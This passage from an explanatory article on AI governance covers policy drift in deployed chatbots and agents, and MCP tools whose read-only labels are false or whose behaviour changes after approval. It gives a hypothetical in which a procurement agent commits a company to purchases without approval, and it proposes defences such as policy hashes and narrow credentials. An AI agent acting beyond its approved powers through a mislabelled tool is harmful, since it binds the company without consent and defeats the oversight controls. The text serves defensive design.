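A system that matches its written policy at launch can later stop matching it. The operators of the chatbot that Paul and Nandy examined rebuilt its library of reference documents every week. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent, while the document describing the system stayed the same. Paul and Nandy's software flags any difference between the library's current hash and the one recorded at the last assessment, and it flagged the first rebuild.

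Companies can also cause drift by loosening the rules a little at a time. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent as a cautious pilot, then drop confirmations and raise its limits until it has the powers of a high-risk system, without anyone ever deciding to give it those powers. In their design, the limits are part of the policy, so raising one means changing the policy. The engine also logs a hash of the policy with every decision, so an investigator can tell which version applied.

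These records help only if someone has to approve the change. If an engineer can raise the limit alone, the log will accurately record the change, even though the rule's owner never approved it.

### Tools that describe themselves

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server provides the tools and a description of each. Under the protocol's 2025 specification, a server could label a tool as read-only, but the label was only a hint that the agent's software should not rely on unless it came from a trusted server.

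Suppose the company lets read-only tools run without approval, and its procurement agent uses a catalogue tool labelled read-only. If the tool also reserves any item the agent looks up, the agent can commit the company to purchases without approval. The runtime check works correctly but relies on a false description. The tool's supplier writes that description, just as a model's supplier writes its model card on Hugging Face.

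The description can also become false later. Microsoft closed another gap, where an MCP server could expand what its tools did after the company had approved it and the protocol couldn't detect the change. Microsoft doesn't explain how it fixed this. A company could store a hash of each tool's description at approval and block the tool if the description changes, but this would miss a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same.

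Copilot's managed settings include lists of allowed and denied MCP servers. These lists control which servers an agent can use, but not what an approved server does with a request. To limit that, the company needs a narrow credential. If the catalogue tool's credential permits only reading, the vendor's system will reject the reservation, regardless of how the tool is labelled.
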